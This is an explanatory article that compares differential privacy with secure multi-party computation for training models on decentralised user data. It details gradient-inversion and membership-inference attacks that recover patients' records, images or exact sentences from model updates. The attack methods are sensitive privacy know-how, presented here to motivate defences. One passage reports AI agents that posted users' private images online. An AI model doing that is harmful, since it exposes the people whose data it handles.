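# Training Machine Learning Models on User Data in Decentralised Systems: Differential Privacy and Secure Multi-Party Computation Compared

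## How are models trained on people's data in decentralised systems?

Decentralised machine learning trains one shared model on data that stay divided among many owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. In the usual approach, by contrast, one company gathers everyone's data on its own servers and trains the model there. The participants in a decentralised system often have no reason to trust one another, and researchers have developed two main techniques for protecting their data. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Differential privacy (DP) adds random noise to a calculation so that the result reveals little about any one person. The two techniques solve different problems and have different drawbacks, and some systems use both.

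### Why developers want user data

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that more training data generally makes an AI tool more accurate, and that many tools collect records of their use by default. Chatbot developers have a further reason to train on their customers' conversations. They have already scraped about as much English text from the web as they can, as King, Klyman and colleagues note in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), and more websites now block the scrapers.

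User data also contain things that public text lacks. Typing on a phone keyboard shows which word people choose next. Telemetry, the reports an app sends about its use and faults, shows where a product fails. Health records connect treatments with patients' outcomes. When Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans for their chats, it said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it wanted to improve coding, analysis and reasoning, and to detect harmful content more accurately. If users agree, it keeps their chats for five years.

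King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six large American developers as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appeared to train by default on users' chats, which can include health and biometric information. The practice has since spread beyond chatbots. In the summer of 2026, Google told users that it would begin training on their search history and on data from Maps, Shopping, Translate and other services, as Smalley reported in *Google to stop blocking search history* (2026). At first, anyone who refused had to give up the history itself. Google dropped that condition on 30 November, when it announced a separate opt-out in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026). Apple instead invites users to opt in, starting with iOS 27, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026).

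### What happens in training

Suppose twenty hospitals want a model that predicts how many days a new patient will stay. No hospital has enough patients to train a good model alone, and none is allowed to share its records with the others.

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. A very crude one for the hospitals has a single parameter, $w$. It takes the number of chronic illnesses a patient has, $x$, and predicts a stay of $wx$ days. (Modern models have millions or billions of parameters, but the procedure is the same.) The loss is a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Here it can be the squared error, $(wx - y)^2$, where $y$ is the number of days the patient really stayed. The gradient is the slope of the loss: it gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew. Training moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction.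 With $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a review of work that combines DP with cryptography, write the step as

$$\theta^{(k+1)} = \theta^{(k)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(k)})$$

where $k$ counts the steps. Let $w$ start at 1, and take a patient with two illnesses who stayed five days. The prediction is two days and the loss is 9. The gradient, $2(wx - y)x$, comes to −12. With a learning rate of 0.05 the parameter rises to 1.6, the prediction becomes 3.2 days, and the loss drops to 3.24. That change in the parameter is an update.

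Computing the gradient over every record at every step would be slow, so training software draws a random batch of records, averages their gradients and makes one update from the average. If the batch also contained a patient with one illness who stayed one day, the prediction for that patient would be right and their gradient would be zero. The average would then be −6, and $w$ would move only to 1.3.

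Decentralised training is possible because gradients can be added together. The average gradient over all twenty hospitals' patients equals the average of the hospitals' own gradients, weighted by how many patients each used. Each hospital can therefore compute its gradient locally, and combining the gradients gives exactly the same training step that a central server holding all the records would have taken.

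However, the gradient also depends on the records. Someone who knows that $w$ was 1 and sees a gradient of −12 from a single patient can work out that $x(y - x) = 6$. Only four pairs of whole numbers satisfy this equation, and one of them is the true record. Larger models have longer gradients, which give an attacker more equations to work with, and researchers have used this to build practical attacks.

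### Who computes, and what they can read

Capano and colleagues distinguish three roles. Input parties own the data, computing parties carry out the calculation, and output parties receive the result. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and the arrangements in use differ mostly in who holds which roles.

In the simplest arrangement, the hospitals send their records to one company's server. The company is the computing party and usually also an output party, and it can read everything. Consumer chatbots work this way. The hospitals would have to trust both the company's good faith and its competence. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which its AI agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, as Mills reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (2026). The images came from people who had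 not opted out of training. Nobody at the company had meant to publish them, but the agents could because the company kept readable copies on its internal training and testing systems. Outsiders can check very little of how a company handles the data. Jennifer King, who led the study of privacy policies, said in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders do not really know what developers remove from the data before training.

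Federated learning leaves the records where they are. A coordinating server sends the current model to the hospitals, and each hospital computes an update on its own patients and returns only that. The server averages the updates and sends out the improved model, often repeating this for hundreds of rounds or more. Hospitals may take several steps between messages to save bandwidth, in which case the result only approximates central training. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) calls the approach promising because raw data remain at their source. But whoever runs the server can read each hospital's update, unless the hospitals add secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. The hospitals also receive a new version of the model every round. Google uses federated learning with masked, noisy updates to predict the next word on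 its phone keyboard, according to Capano and colleagues.

Each message in federated learning is about as large as the model. With ten million parameters at four bytes each, that is 40 megabytes per participant per round, or 40 gigabytes over a thousand rounds. A hospital could handle this traffic easily, but it would be a problem for someone using a phone with a monthly data allowance.

Outsourced learning moves training back to servers but keeps the records unreadable. Each hospital splits its data into secret shares, random-looking pieces that are useless unless enough of them are combined, and sends one share to each of, say, three separately managed servers. The hospital can then go offline. The servers run the entire training procedure on the shares, exchanging messages as they go, and no operator can read a record, a gradient or even the model. At the end, the hospitals can have the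 model reassembled or leave it in shares to keep it secret. The collusion threshold, $t$, is the largest number of operators who can pool what they have without exposing anything. If $t$ is one, any two of the three operators can rebuild every record.

Peer-to-peer training has no server. Each hospital keeps its own copy of the model, improves it on its own patients, and sends it to a few neighbours in the network. It then replaces its copy with an average of its own and theirs. Over many rounds, what is learned from one hospital's patients spreads to the others. Singh, Lu and colleagues favour such designs in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* because a central coordinator controls access and everyone else has to accommodate its interests. Their argument is about power and doesn't settle the privacy question. A neighbour that receives a hospital's model every round is in much the same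 position as the server in federated training, and each hospital has several such neighbours.

A blockchain network changes who does the computing and why. A blockchain is a network of computers, called nodes, that jointly keep an append-only record called a ledger. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that all the nodes run in the same way, so it can, for instance, release a payment when a condition is met without any company approving it. Stake is money that a node deposits and can lose if others show that it broke the rules. Sybil identities appear to be separate participants, but one person controls them all.

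In a typical design, the hospitals, or a company that wants their model, would put a fee into a smart contract. Nodes with enough stake would take the job, train the model away from the ledger (copying large files to every node would be very expensive), and post a short record of the result. The contract would then pay them. The training could be federated, outsourced or peer-to-peer. Networks with such payments do attract people. *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* (Winn) describes how more than 140,000 users of one such network pooled their Reddit data to train a model that they would own.

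Strangers may run the nodes in a decentralised system. Singh and colleagues warn that anonymity lets malicious participants corrupt a model without being held accountable, and that free riders will try to benefit without contributing. In outsourced learning, a threshold of one corrupt operator in three is a meaningful safeguard when the operators are identifiable organisations with reputations, such as a university, a charity and a ministry, but on an open network one party may own all three nodes.

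| Arrangement | Who can read the hospitals' records | Who can read one hospital's update | Who receives the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's server | The company | The company | The company and whomever it chooses |
| Federated learning | Each hospital, its own only | The server's operator, unless secure aggregation hides it | Every hospital, every round; usually the server's operator as well |
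| Outsourced learning | Each hospital, its own only; server operators if more than $t$ collude | Nobody, unless more than $t$ operators collude | Whomever the hospitals choose, at the end |
| Peer-to-peer training | Each hospital, its own only | Its neighbours, at least approximately | Every hospital, in slightly different copies |
| Blockchain network | As in whichever method the nodes run, plus every reader of the ledger for anything posted there | The same | Whomever the contract names, or everyone if the model goes on a public ledger |

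### Input privacy, output privacy and their price

The table mixes two kinds of exposure. The two middle columns concern input privacy, which protects the data from the parties that compute on them. Output privacy protects the data from those who receive the result. It matters in every row because a trained model can carry traces of individual records. For example, an attacker may be able to tell from a model's answers whether a particular patient was in the training data.

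MPC provides input privacy, which means the computing parties learn nothing about the records beyond what the protocol deliberately reveals. DP limits what anyone can infer about one patient from the result, which is called output privacy.

MPC and DP cannot replace each other. If the hospitals trained a model under MPC alone and published it, it would be almost the same model that a single trusted server would have produced, with the same traces of patients' data in it. If they instead gave their records to a company that trained with DP, the published model would reveal little about any one patient, but the company would still have the records. Local DP, in which each participant adds noise before sending anything, offers some protection against both risks but makes the model considerably less accurate.

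Designers therefore trade off three quantities, which Capano and colleagues call privacy, accuracy and performance. Accuracy is how well the finished model predicts for new patients. Performance is how much time and bandwidth the system needs. Privacy is the strength of the guarantee, which depends partly on whom one must trust for it to hold. A guarantee that relies on one company's honesty is weaker than one that also holds against that company, even if the formula is identical.

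DP mainly reduces accuracy, while MPC mainly slows training. Byrd and Polychroniadou (2020), in *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications*, write that noise makes the shared model less accurate, whereas adding MPC further limits what the coordinating server can recover "without additional accuracy loss". They were training a fairly simple model, logistic regression, to detect credit card fraud, and in federated learning the cryptography only has to add up updates. In outsourced learning, the servers must also approximate functions that are hard to compute on shares, and they work with numbers of limited precision, so Capano and colleagues attribute some loss of accuracy to the cryptography as well. They also report that outsourced training can be a thousand times slower than training on readable data.

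Singh and colleagues go further and call secure computation over decentralised data "practically infeasible". That claim is too strong for small models and for federated sums, which Google computes for its keyboard, but it is probably still fair for a large neural network trained entirely on secret shares.

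## What can leak when the raw data never leave the user?

Federated learning keeps each hospital's records on its own computers, but the hospital shares model updates calculated from those records. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from these updates, which is called gradient inversion. In membership inference, a more modest attack, the attacker already has a record, such as one patient's file, and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. That alone can do harm. If an HIV clinic trained the model on its patients' records, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis.

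Which attack a party can try depends on what it sees.

| Party | What it sees | What it can attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the server | Every hospital's update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Gradient inversion and membership inference |
| Another hospital | Each new version of the model, and its own updates | The same attacks on the other hospitals' combined update |
| User of the finished model | The model's answers, and sometimes its parameters | Membership inference, and occasionally extraction of memorised text |

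### How a gradient carries a record

The one-parameter model of hospital stays left an attacker with four possible records. A second parameter removes the doubt. Suppose the model predicts $wx + b$ days, where $b$, the bias, is a number of days added for every patient. The gradient of the squared error now has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2(wx + b - y)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2(wx + b - y)$$

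The first part is the second multiplied by $x$, so dividing the first by the second gives $x$. For the patient with two illnesses who stayed five days, with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the two parts are −12 and −6. Their ratio is 2, the number of illnesses. Substituting $x = 2$ into the second equation gives $y = 5$, the number of days, so the attacker has the whole record.

The same division works on a neural network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes in every number in the record. The gradient of each of a neuron's weights equals the corresponding input times a common factor, and the gradient of the neuron's bias equals that factor. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient therefore recovers the entire input, whether it is ten laboratory values or a photograph.

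Averaging gradients over a batch makes individual records harder to recover. If the batch also includes a patient with four illnesses who stayed five days, the averaged gradient becomes −10 and −4. The ratio is then 2.5, which matches neither patient's record. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the correctly scaled gradient of such a layer is always a mixture of the inputs with weights that add up to one (here three quarters and one quarter). However, many networks use neurons that switch off for some inputs, and those inputs contribute nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch switches a neuron on, that neuron's ratio equals that record.

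Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, turned this into an attack on whole batches. The server finds a record that some neuron has isolated, tries every possible label until one accounts for the observed gradient, and subtracts the record's contribution. A neuron that two records had activated may then have only one left, which the server can recover in the same way. Without tampering with anything, the server recovered 99.7% of the photographs in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a standard image collection, 94.7% in batches of 128, and 17.5% in batches of 256. The network was small and untrained, with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, and the client took a single training step. Recovery also depended heavily on the data. With handwritten digits, the server recovered 48% of a batch of 64 and under 2% of a batch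 of 128.

Unusual records leaked first because they activate neurons that few other records activate. If the same is true of medical data, patients with rare conditions are the most exposed.

Where no neuron isolates a record, an attacker can still try to guess it. They start from a random input, compute its gradient, and adjust the input until its gradient matches the one the user shared. Amazon Science's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* describes a test of this method on images of handwritten letters. The method recovered single letters exactly, and three letters from a batch of seven.

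### What a curious server can compute

These attacks need the gradient, but clients in federated learning often send back updated parameters instead. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) worked out when the server can recover the gradient from these parameters. They studied federated fine-tuning, in which a provider trains a model centrally and users then adapt it on their own devices. They assumed an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but analyses whatever it receives.

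If a client takes exactly one plain training step, its parameters change by $-\eta$ times the gradient. The server has the learning rate $\eta$, so it can divide the change by $-\eta$ to recover the gradient. In the experiment, the result matched the client's gradient exactly. When every client takes one step, the server can also divide the change in the shared model by $-\eta$ to get the average gradient over everybody's records, without seeing any individual client's update.

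The calculation fails when a client takes several local steps, because every step after the first starts from parameters that the server never receives. It also fails with momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, with learning rates that differ among clients, and with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step separately.

An inexact gradient can still reveal a record. Suppose the hospital takes two steps on its one patient with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.05$. Dividing the total change by $-\eta$ gives −18 for $w$ and −9 for $b$, which is not the gradient at the starting point. Their ratio is still $x = 2$, because each step changes $w$ by $x$ times as much as $b$. This shortcut fails once the hospital trains on many different patients, and it would fail even for one patient if the hospital used Adam.

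Perifanis and Pavlidis then tried to recover private sketches. The clients trained only the model's last layer, which has 12,810 parameters. From one client's update on five sketches, the server identified all five labels (circle, star and so on), although this depended on a well-chosen setting, and a simpler rule found four. The drawings themselves hardly leaked, as the reconstructions were generic circles and stars with a higher pixel error than a blank canvas. From the combined update of five or ten clients, the server got 75% of the labels right, less than the 80% it would have scored by assuming an even spread of labels.

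These results are reassuring about sums, but only in this setting. Each experiment ran once, on sketches chosen because they were atypical, and an update to the last layer contains much less information than an update to the whole model. Leaked labels would also matter more in hospital data than in sketches, since the label may be the diagnosis.

### Stealing sentences from the sum

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) took the position of an ordinary participant and attacked combined updates to a whole language model. They describe the attacker as a malicious client in the abstract, but in the experiments it follows the protocol and needs no help from the server.

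Every client receives the model before and after each round. The attacker subtracts one from the other and divides by the learning rate, which gives the average gradient $G$ of all $c$ clients. It then removes its own gradient:

$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

If five clients' gradients for a parameter average 4 and the attacker's own gradient is 8, the other four average 3. The attacker then uses a four-stage search to look for sentences in this remainder.

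1. It lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the others used. The model's input table has one row per token, and in many models only the rows of tokens that occurred have a gradient. In one test this step found 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones.
2. It builds candidate sentences from those tokens, one token at a time. At each point it prefers continuations that read fluently and also fit the gradient. Without the gradient's guidance the attack recovered nothing.
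3. It checks each candidate by computing the gradient the sentence would have caused. At least three of the sentence's tokens must show that contribution in the remainder, all at about the same strength.
4. It subtracts the confirmed sentences and starts again on what is left.

About half of the recovered sentences came from repeating the attack. Four clients trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 film-review sentences each, cut off at 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences. Seven further passes that found new sentences brought the total to 100, all word for word and with no false ones.

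Earlier attacks were limited by the model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. When a batch contains more tokens than that, the strongest older method can no longer tell which tokens are in it. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from sums with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, where the older attacks recovered none. Some individual runs did better, including one that recovered 123 of 128 emails. Counting only exact matches slightly disadvantages the strongest older method, which cannot recover a sentence's last token, but the new attack also scored higher in almost every setting on measures that give credit for partial matches.

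The tests used Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and the much larger GPT-J-6B, with film reviews, medical texts and emails from the energy company Enron. The tests ranged from four clients with eight sentences each to 32 clients with 128 each. The recovered emails included names, telephone numbers and a street address. On one data-centre GPU, the attack took about a minute or less for 32 sentences and 11 to 19 minutes for 64.

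Recovery falls as the sum grows. It was a little over 40% with 512 short sentences in the sum and approached zero in the largest sums. Long sentences are also harder to recover. At 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong. The full method also depends on a particular internal layout, which the Pythia models and GPT-J share. On GPT-2, which has a different layout, a reduced version recovered 38 sentences correctly across all the tests and accepted another 19 that were wrong.

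Shrikanth and colleagues tested several defences on the film-review task. Adding random noise to the gradients stopped the attack at every noise level they tried. Clipping, which shrinks large gradients to a fixed maximum length, made no difference, and neither did varying the learning rate and number of local steps across 20 combinations. FedAdam, in which the server uses an Adam-like rule to update the model, cut recovery to zero, but they point out that an attacker who took the rule into account might still succeed.

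### Why hiding the updates is not enough

Secure aggregation would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker needs only the sum of the updates, which secure aggregation delivers by design. In Amazon Science's tests, three parties combined their gradients under MPC. The server's attack on a single party's gradient recovered nothing, but a participant who attacked the combined gradient recovered eight of the nine training images. That participant had first added a specially built layer to the model, so the attack requires some control over the model's design. A dishonest server can also get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different users, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) demonstrated in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*.

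Secure aggregation hides which participant supplied a record. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes pharmaceutical companies that trained a model together. One company could test whether any company in the group had used a certain sample, but could not tell which one, provided that all of them took part in every round. That may be enough to protect a trade secret. It protects a patient much less, because the record identifies them whichever hospital it came from.

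Outsourced learning hides the whole training run, including the sums. The attacker then has only the released model, which can be enough for membership inference. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compared fine-tuned language models with the public models they started from. They looked only at the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's first guess at the next token was wrong. If the text was in the training data, fine-tuning had usually raised the probability of the right token there, even though the model still ranked another token higher. Their score is the total rise in probability at those places divided by the total fall (both on a logarithmic scale). Computing it takes one run of each model and requires access to the token probabilities.

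When Llama-2-7B was fully fine-tuned on news articles, the test identified 99.0% of the training texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. How useful this is to an attacker depends on how many candidate texts they must sift. Among 10,000 texts, of which 100 were in the training data, the test would find 99 and raise 99 false alarms. At a stricter setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it would still find 98 and raise about ten false alarms.

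MPC would leave these figures almost unchanged, since it produces nearly the same model. The fine-tuning method matters far more. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest, detection on the same model fell from 99.0% to 17.6%. Membership inference is also much less effective against models trained from scratch on huge amounts of web text, as Ilić and colleagues acknowledge, because such training goes over each text only a few times. The twenty hospitals are closer to the dangerous case, because their dataset is small and training goes over it many times.

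### How far large batches and local steps can be relied on

Nearly every reconstruction attack works less well as more records go into an update. A hospital can reduce the risk by choosing a large batch, but a phone user who typed thirty messages today doesn't have enough data to do the same. *ARES* (2026) reports that the usual guess-and-adjust attacks work on batches of fewer than 64 records. Newer attacks keep raising that limit, most of all when the server tampers with the model. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, the server adjusted the first layer before sending the model out and recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred records on many datasets.

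Taking several local steps also makes reconstruction significantly harder, according to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025). The paper notes that real systems usually take several steps, although attack studies often assume only one. The finding may not always hold, since the 20 settings made no difference to Shrikanth and colleagues' attack.

The best evidence that the danger is overstated comes from Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They tested guess-and-adjust attacks on modern image models and concluded that reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server looks improbable, even when the update comes from a single image. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. Their conclusion doesn't cover servers that tamper with the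 model, attackers who already have a good statistical picture of the data, or data other than images, so it doesn't conflict with the recovered emails. It suggests that a hospital training a modern image model has less to fear from its server than one fine-tuning a language model on doctors' notes.

All these findings concern particular attacks, and the failure of one attack does not rule out a better one. A bound on leakage that holds against any attacker has to come from noise of the kind that DP prescribes. Without such a bound, regulators have to judge case by case. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy authority concluded that the model parameters each provider shared might expose patients' information through gradient inversion, and the project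 was not extended.

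## What does differential privacy guarantee, and how much accuracy does it cost?

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same calculation, one on data that include a particular patient's record and one on data that leave it out. If each possible result is almost as likely in one run as in the other, the result reveals little about that patient. This holds even against an attacker who already has every other record.

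### The definition

Let $M$ be the calculation, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. In the standard form, which Capano and colleagues use, $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from random noise inside $M$, so a calculation without noise can satisfy the definition only if it ignores the data. The privacy budget consists of ε and δ, and smaller values give stronger protection. The δ term is an allowance for failure and has to be tiny. A hospital with $n$ patients that published the full record of one randomly chosen patient would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/$n$, so practitioners usually set δ well below that.

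When δ is zero, ε limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a patient was in the data. Seeing the result multiplies the attacker's prior odds by the ratio of the result's probabilities with and without that patient's data, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This limit is 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

| Attacker's belief before seeing the result | Highest belief afterwards, ε = 1 | Highest belief afterwards, ε = 8 |
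|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.027% | 23% |

DP does not hide general patterns. If the hospitals' model shows that patients with four chronic illnesses stay longer, anyone who knows that a patient has four illnesses can guess that the patient will have a long stay. They could make the same guess even if that patient's record had never been in the data.

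### Adding enough noise

The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest change that one record can make to the answer, which is called the calculation's sensitivity. A count of patients with diabetes has a sensitivity of 1. The total length of all patients' stays has unlimited sensitivity unless the hospital counts at most, say, 60 days per stay.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise whose probability density falls by a factor of $e$ for each additional distance $b$ from zero, where $b$ is set to the sensitivity divided by ε. One record shifts the true answer by at most the sensitivity, so it changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This guarantee holds with δ = 0.

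The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from a bell curve. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give the usual rule for its standard deviation, which is safe for ε up to about 1:

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta_2 \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta_2$ is the sensitivity. For a single count at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the rule gives noise with a standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise. Gaussian noise works better when the answer is a long list of numbers, such as a gradient. Laplace noise grows in proportion to the sum of the absolute changes one record can make to the numbers, whereas Gaussian noise grows in proportion to the length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares). If one record can change each of a million numbers by 1, the sum is a million and the length is 1,000.

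### What further use costs

Once a result satisfies DP, further computation on it cannot weaken the guarantee unless that computation uses the original data again. Because of this property, called immunity to post-processing, a hospital can let people query a model trained with DP any number of times without using more of its privacy budget.

Each new calculation on the data uses up some of the privacy budget. The simplest composition rule adds up the ε and δ values. Two releases at ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 2, which lets the odds change by a factor of up to 7.4. A thousand training steps at ε = 0.1 each would add up to ε = 100.

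That sum usually overstates the privacy loss by a wide margin. If someone asks for the same number 1,000 times and each answer has fresh Gaussian noise, averaging the answers shrinks the noise by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The data holder can therefore restore the original protection by adding about 32 times as much noise to each answer, rather than the 1,000 times that simple addition implies. Programs called privacy accountants calculate the combined privacy loss for entire training runs in this way.

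The privacy budget covers all models trained on the same data. If the hospitals train a second model on the same patients' data, its privacy loss adds to that of the first.

### Private training, step by step

DP-SGD, the standard method, applies these ideas to the training loop.

1. The software draws a random batch, including each record independently with a small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every record in the batch.
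3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length $C$.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides by the batch size $B$, updates the model, and has the accountant record the cost.

As a formula, the gradient that reaches the model is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

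The patient with two illnesses who stayed five days had a gradient of −12 and −6, with a length of 13.4. Clipping to $C = 1$ reduces it to −0.89 and −0.45. The ratio of the two entries still reveals the number of illnesses, which is why clipping alone did nothing to stop the attack that recovered sentences. With $\sigma = 1$, each entry then receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is larger than either clipped entry.

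In a batch of two patients, that noise would drown out the gradient. In a batch of 10,000, the noise on the average is 0.0001 per parameter, while the averaged gradient can have a length of up to 1. But the noise adds up across parameters, so for a model with a million of them, the noise vector has a length of about 0.1. Private training therefore works better with large batches and small models.

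Random sampling reduces the privacy loss from each step, because the attacker cannot tell whether a given patient was in the batch. If a step has ε = 1 for the records in the batch, and each record had a 1% chance of being included, the step's ε for any one patient falls to $\ln(1 + 0.01(e - 1))$, or about 0.017. This reduction does not apply if the attacker can see who took part, as the server in federated learning often can.

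Most software shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, which is faster than independent sampling. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) notes that most implementations nevertheless report the ε for independent sampling. Shuffled batches have weaker provable guarantees, so many published values of ε overstate the privacy protection.

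DP-SGD also takes longer than ordinary training because it computes a gradient for each example instead of one for the whole batch. Capano and colleagues found that a naive implementation of clipping could slow the training of a three-layer network by a factor of 200. Good implementations avoid most of this slowdown by processing many examples in parallel.

### Protecting a record or a person

Differential privacy protects a chosen privacy unit, which is the data by which the two datasets in the definition differ. This unit is one record, such as a message, in record-level DP and everything one person contributed in user-level DP.

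For someone with $k$ records in the data, a record-level guarantee of ε weakens to $k\varepsilon$. If a chatbot user has 3,000 messages and the record-level ε is 1, the guarantee only limits the change in an attacker's odds to a factor of $e^{3000}$, a number with over 1,300 digits. Any single message is still well protected, but if the user mentions the same illness in hundreds of them, the guarantee puts no useful limit on what the model reveals about that illness.

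To protect each person, the trainer can cap the number of messages from each user, or combine each user's messages into one update and clip it. The second method suits federated learning on phones, because each phone already sends a single update. Protecting people this way makes the effective dataset smaller. If 10,000 people each contribute a hundred messages, the dataset has a million records but only 10,000 users, so the noise can be up to a hundred times as large relative to the signal for the same ε.

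The twenty hospitals would do better to merge each patient's repeat admissions into one record and then clip each patient's gradient. If they clipped each hospital's whole update instead, averaging over twenty updates would hardly reduce the noise.

### Central, local and shuffled noise

Suppose 10,000 phone users each have a yes-or-no answer to a sensitive question, and a company wants to know how many answers are yes. All three arrangements below use ε = 1.

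In central DP, a trusted party collects the true answers, counts them and adds Laplace noise once. The sensitivity is 1, so $b = 1$ and the standard error is $\sqrt{2}\,b$, or about 1.4 people. The error would be the same for ten million users.

In local DP, nobody sees a true answer. Under randomised response, each phone sends the true answer with probability $p$ and the opposite answer otherwise. The ratio $p/(1-p)$ has to equal $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $p = e/(1+e) = 0.731$. If $c$ of the $n$ users have a true yes, the expected number of yes reports is $cp + (n-c)(1-p)$. Having received $R$ of them, the company solves for $c$:

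$$\hat{c} = \frac{R - n(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

Each report has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the standard error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}{2p-1} = \frac{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.731 \times 0.269}}{0.462} \approx 96$$

An error of 96 is tolerable if 3,000 people would say yes, but it makes the estimate useless if only 100 would. Capano and colleagues mention a telemetry system at Google that used local DP and missed a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

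Shuffled DP lies between central and local DP. A separate party, the shuffler, removes the names from the reports and mixes up their order before the company sees them. Each report then needs much less noise, because it is hidden among the others. If every phone flips its answer with a probability of 1 in 200, about 50 of the 10,000 reports are false, and the standard error is about 7. The mixed reports satisfy ε = 1 with δ below one in a million, provided nearly all the phones follow the rules. Against a shuffler that kept the names, each report would have only the weaker guarantee of ε = 5.3.

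| Arrangement | Whom users must trust | Standard error for 10,000 users | How the error grows with $n$ users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The party that counts | 1.4 | Not at all |
| Shuffled | The shuffler, and most other users | About 7 | As $\log n$ |
| Local | Nobody | 96 | As $\sqrt{n}$ |

Training has the same gap. If each of 10,000 users adds enough noise to hide their own gradient, the average gradient has 100 times as much noise as it would if a trusted central party added the noise. An MPC protocol can take that party's place, giving users the same accuracy without anyone reading their data.

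### What private language models lose

The clearest measure of how much accuracy language models lose under DP comes from VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with DP. The model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appeared in the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit, so the bound for a short document with seven copies is ε = 14. In most source datasets, documents appeared fewer than three times.

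The percentage scores below compare VaultGemma with a recent Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQA, everyday social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
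| TriviaQA, factual recall | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judge it to be as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap, since Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. The model showed no detectable memorisation. When the team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model did so for some passages.

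The large loss on TriviaQA is expected. Sinha and McKenna explain that a model trained with DP essentially cannot learn a fact that appears in only one sequence. This limit applies equally to a patient's diagnosis and an obscure historical date.

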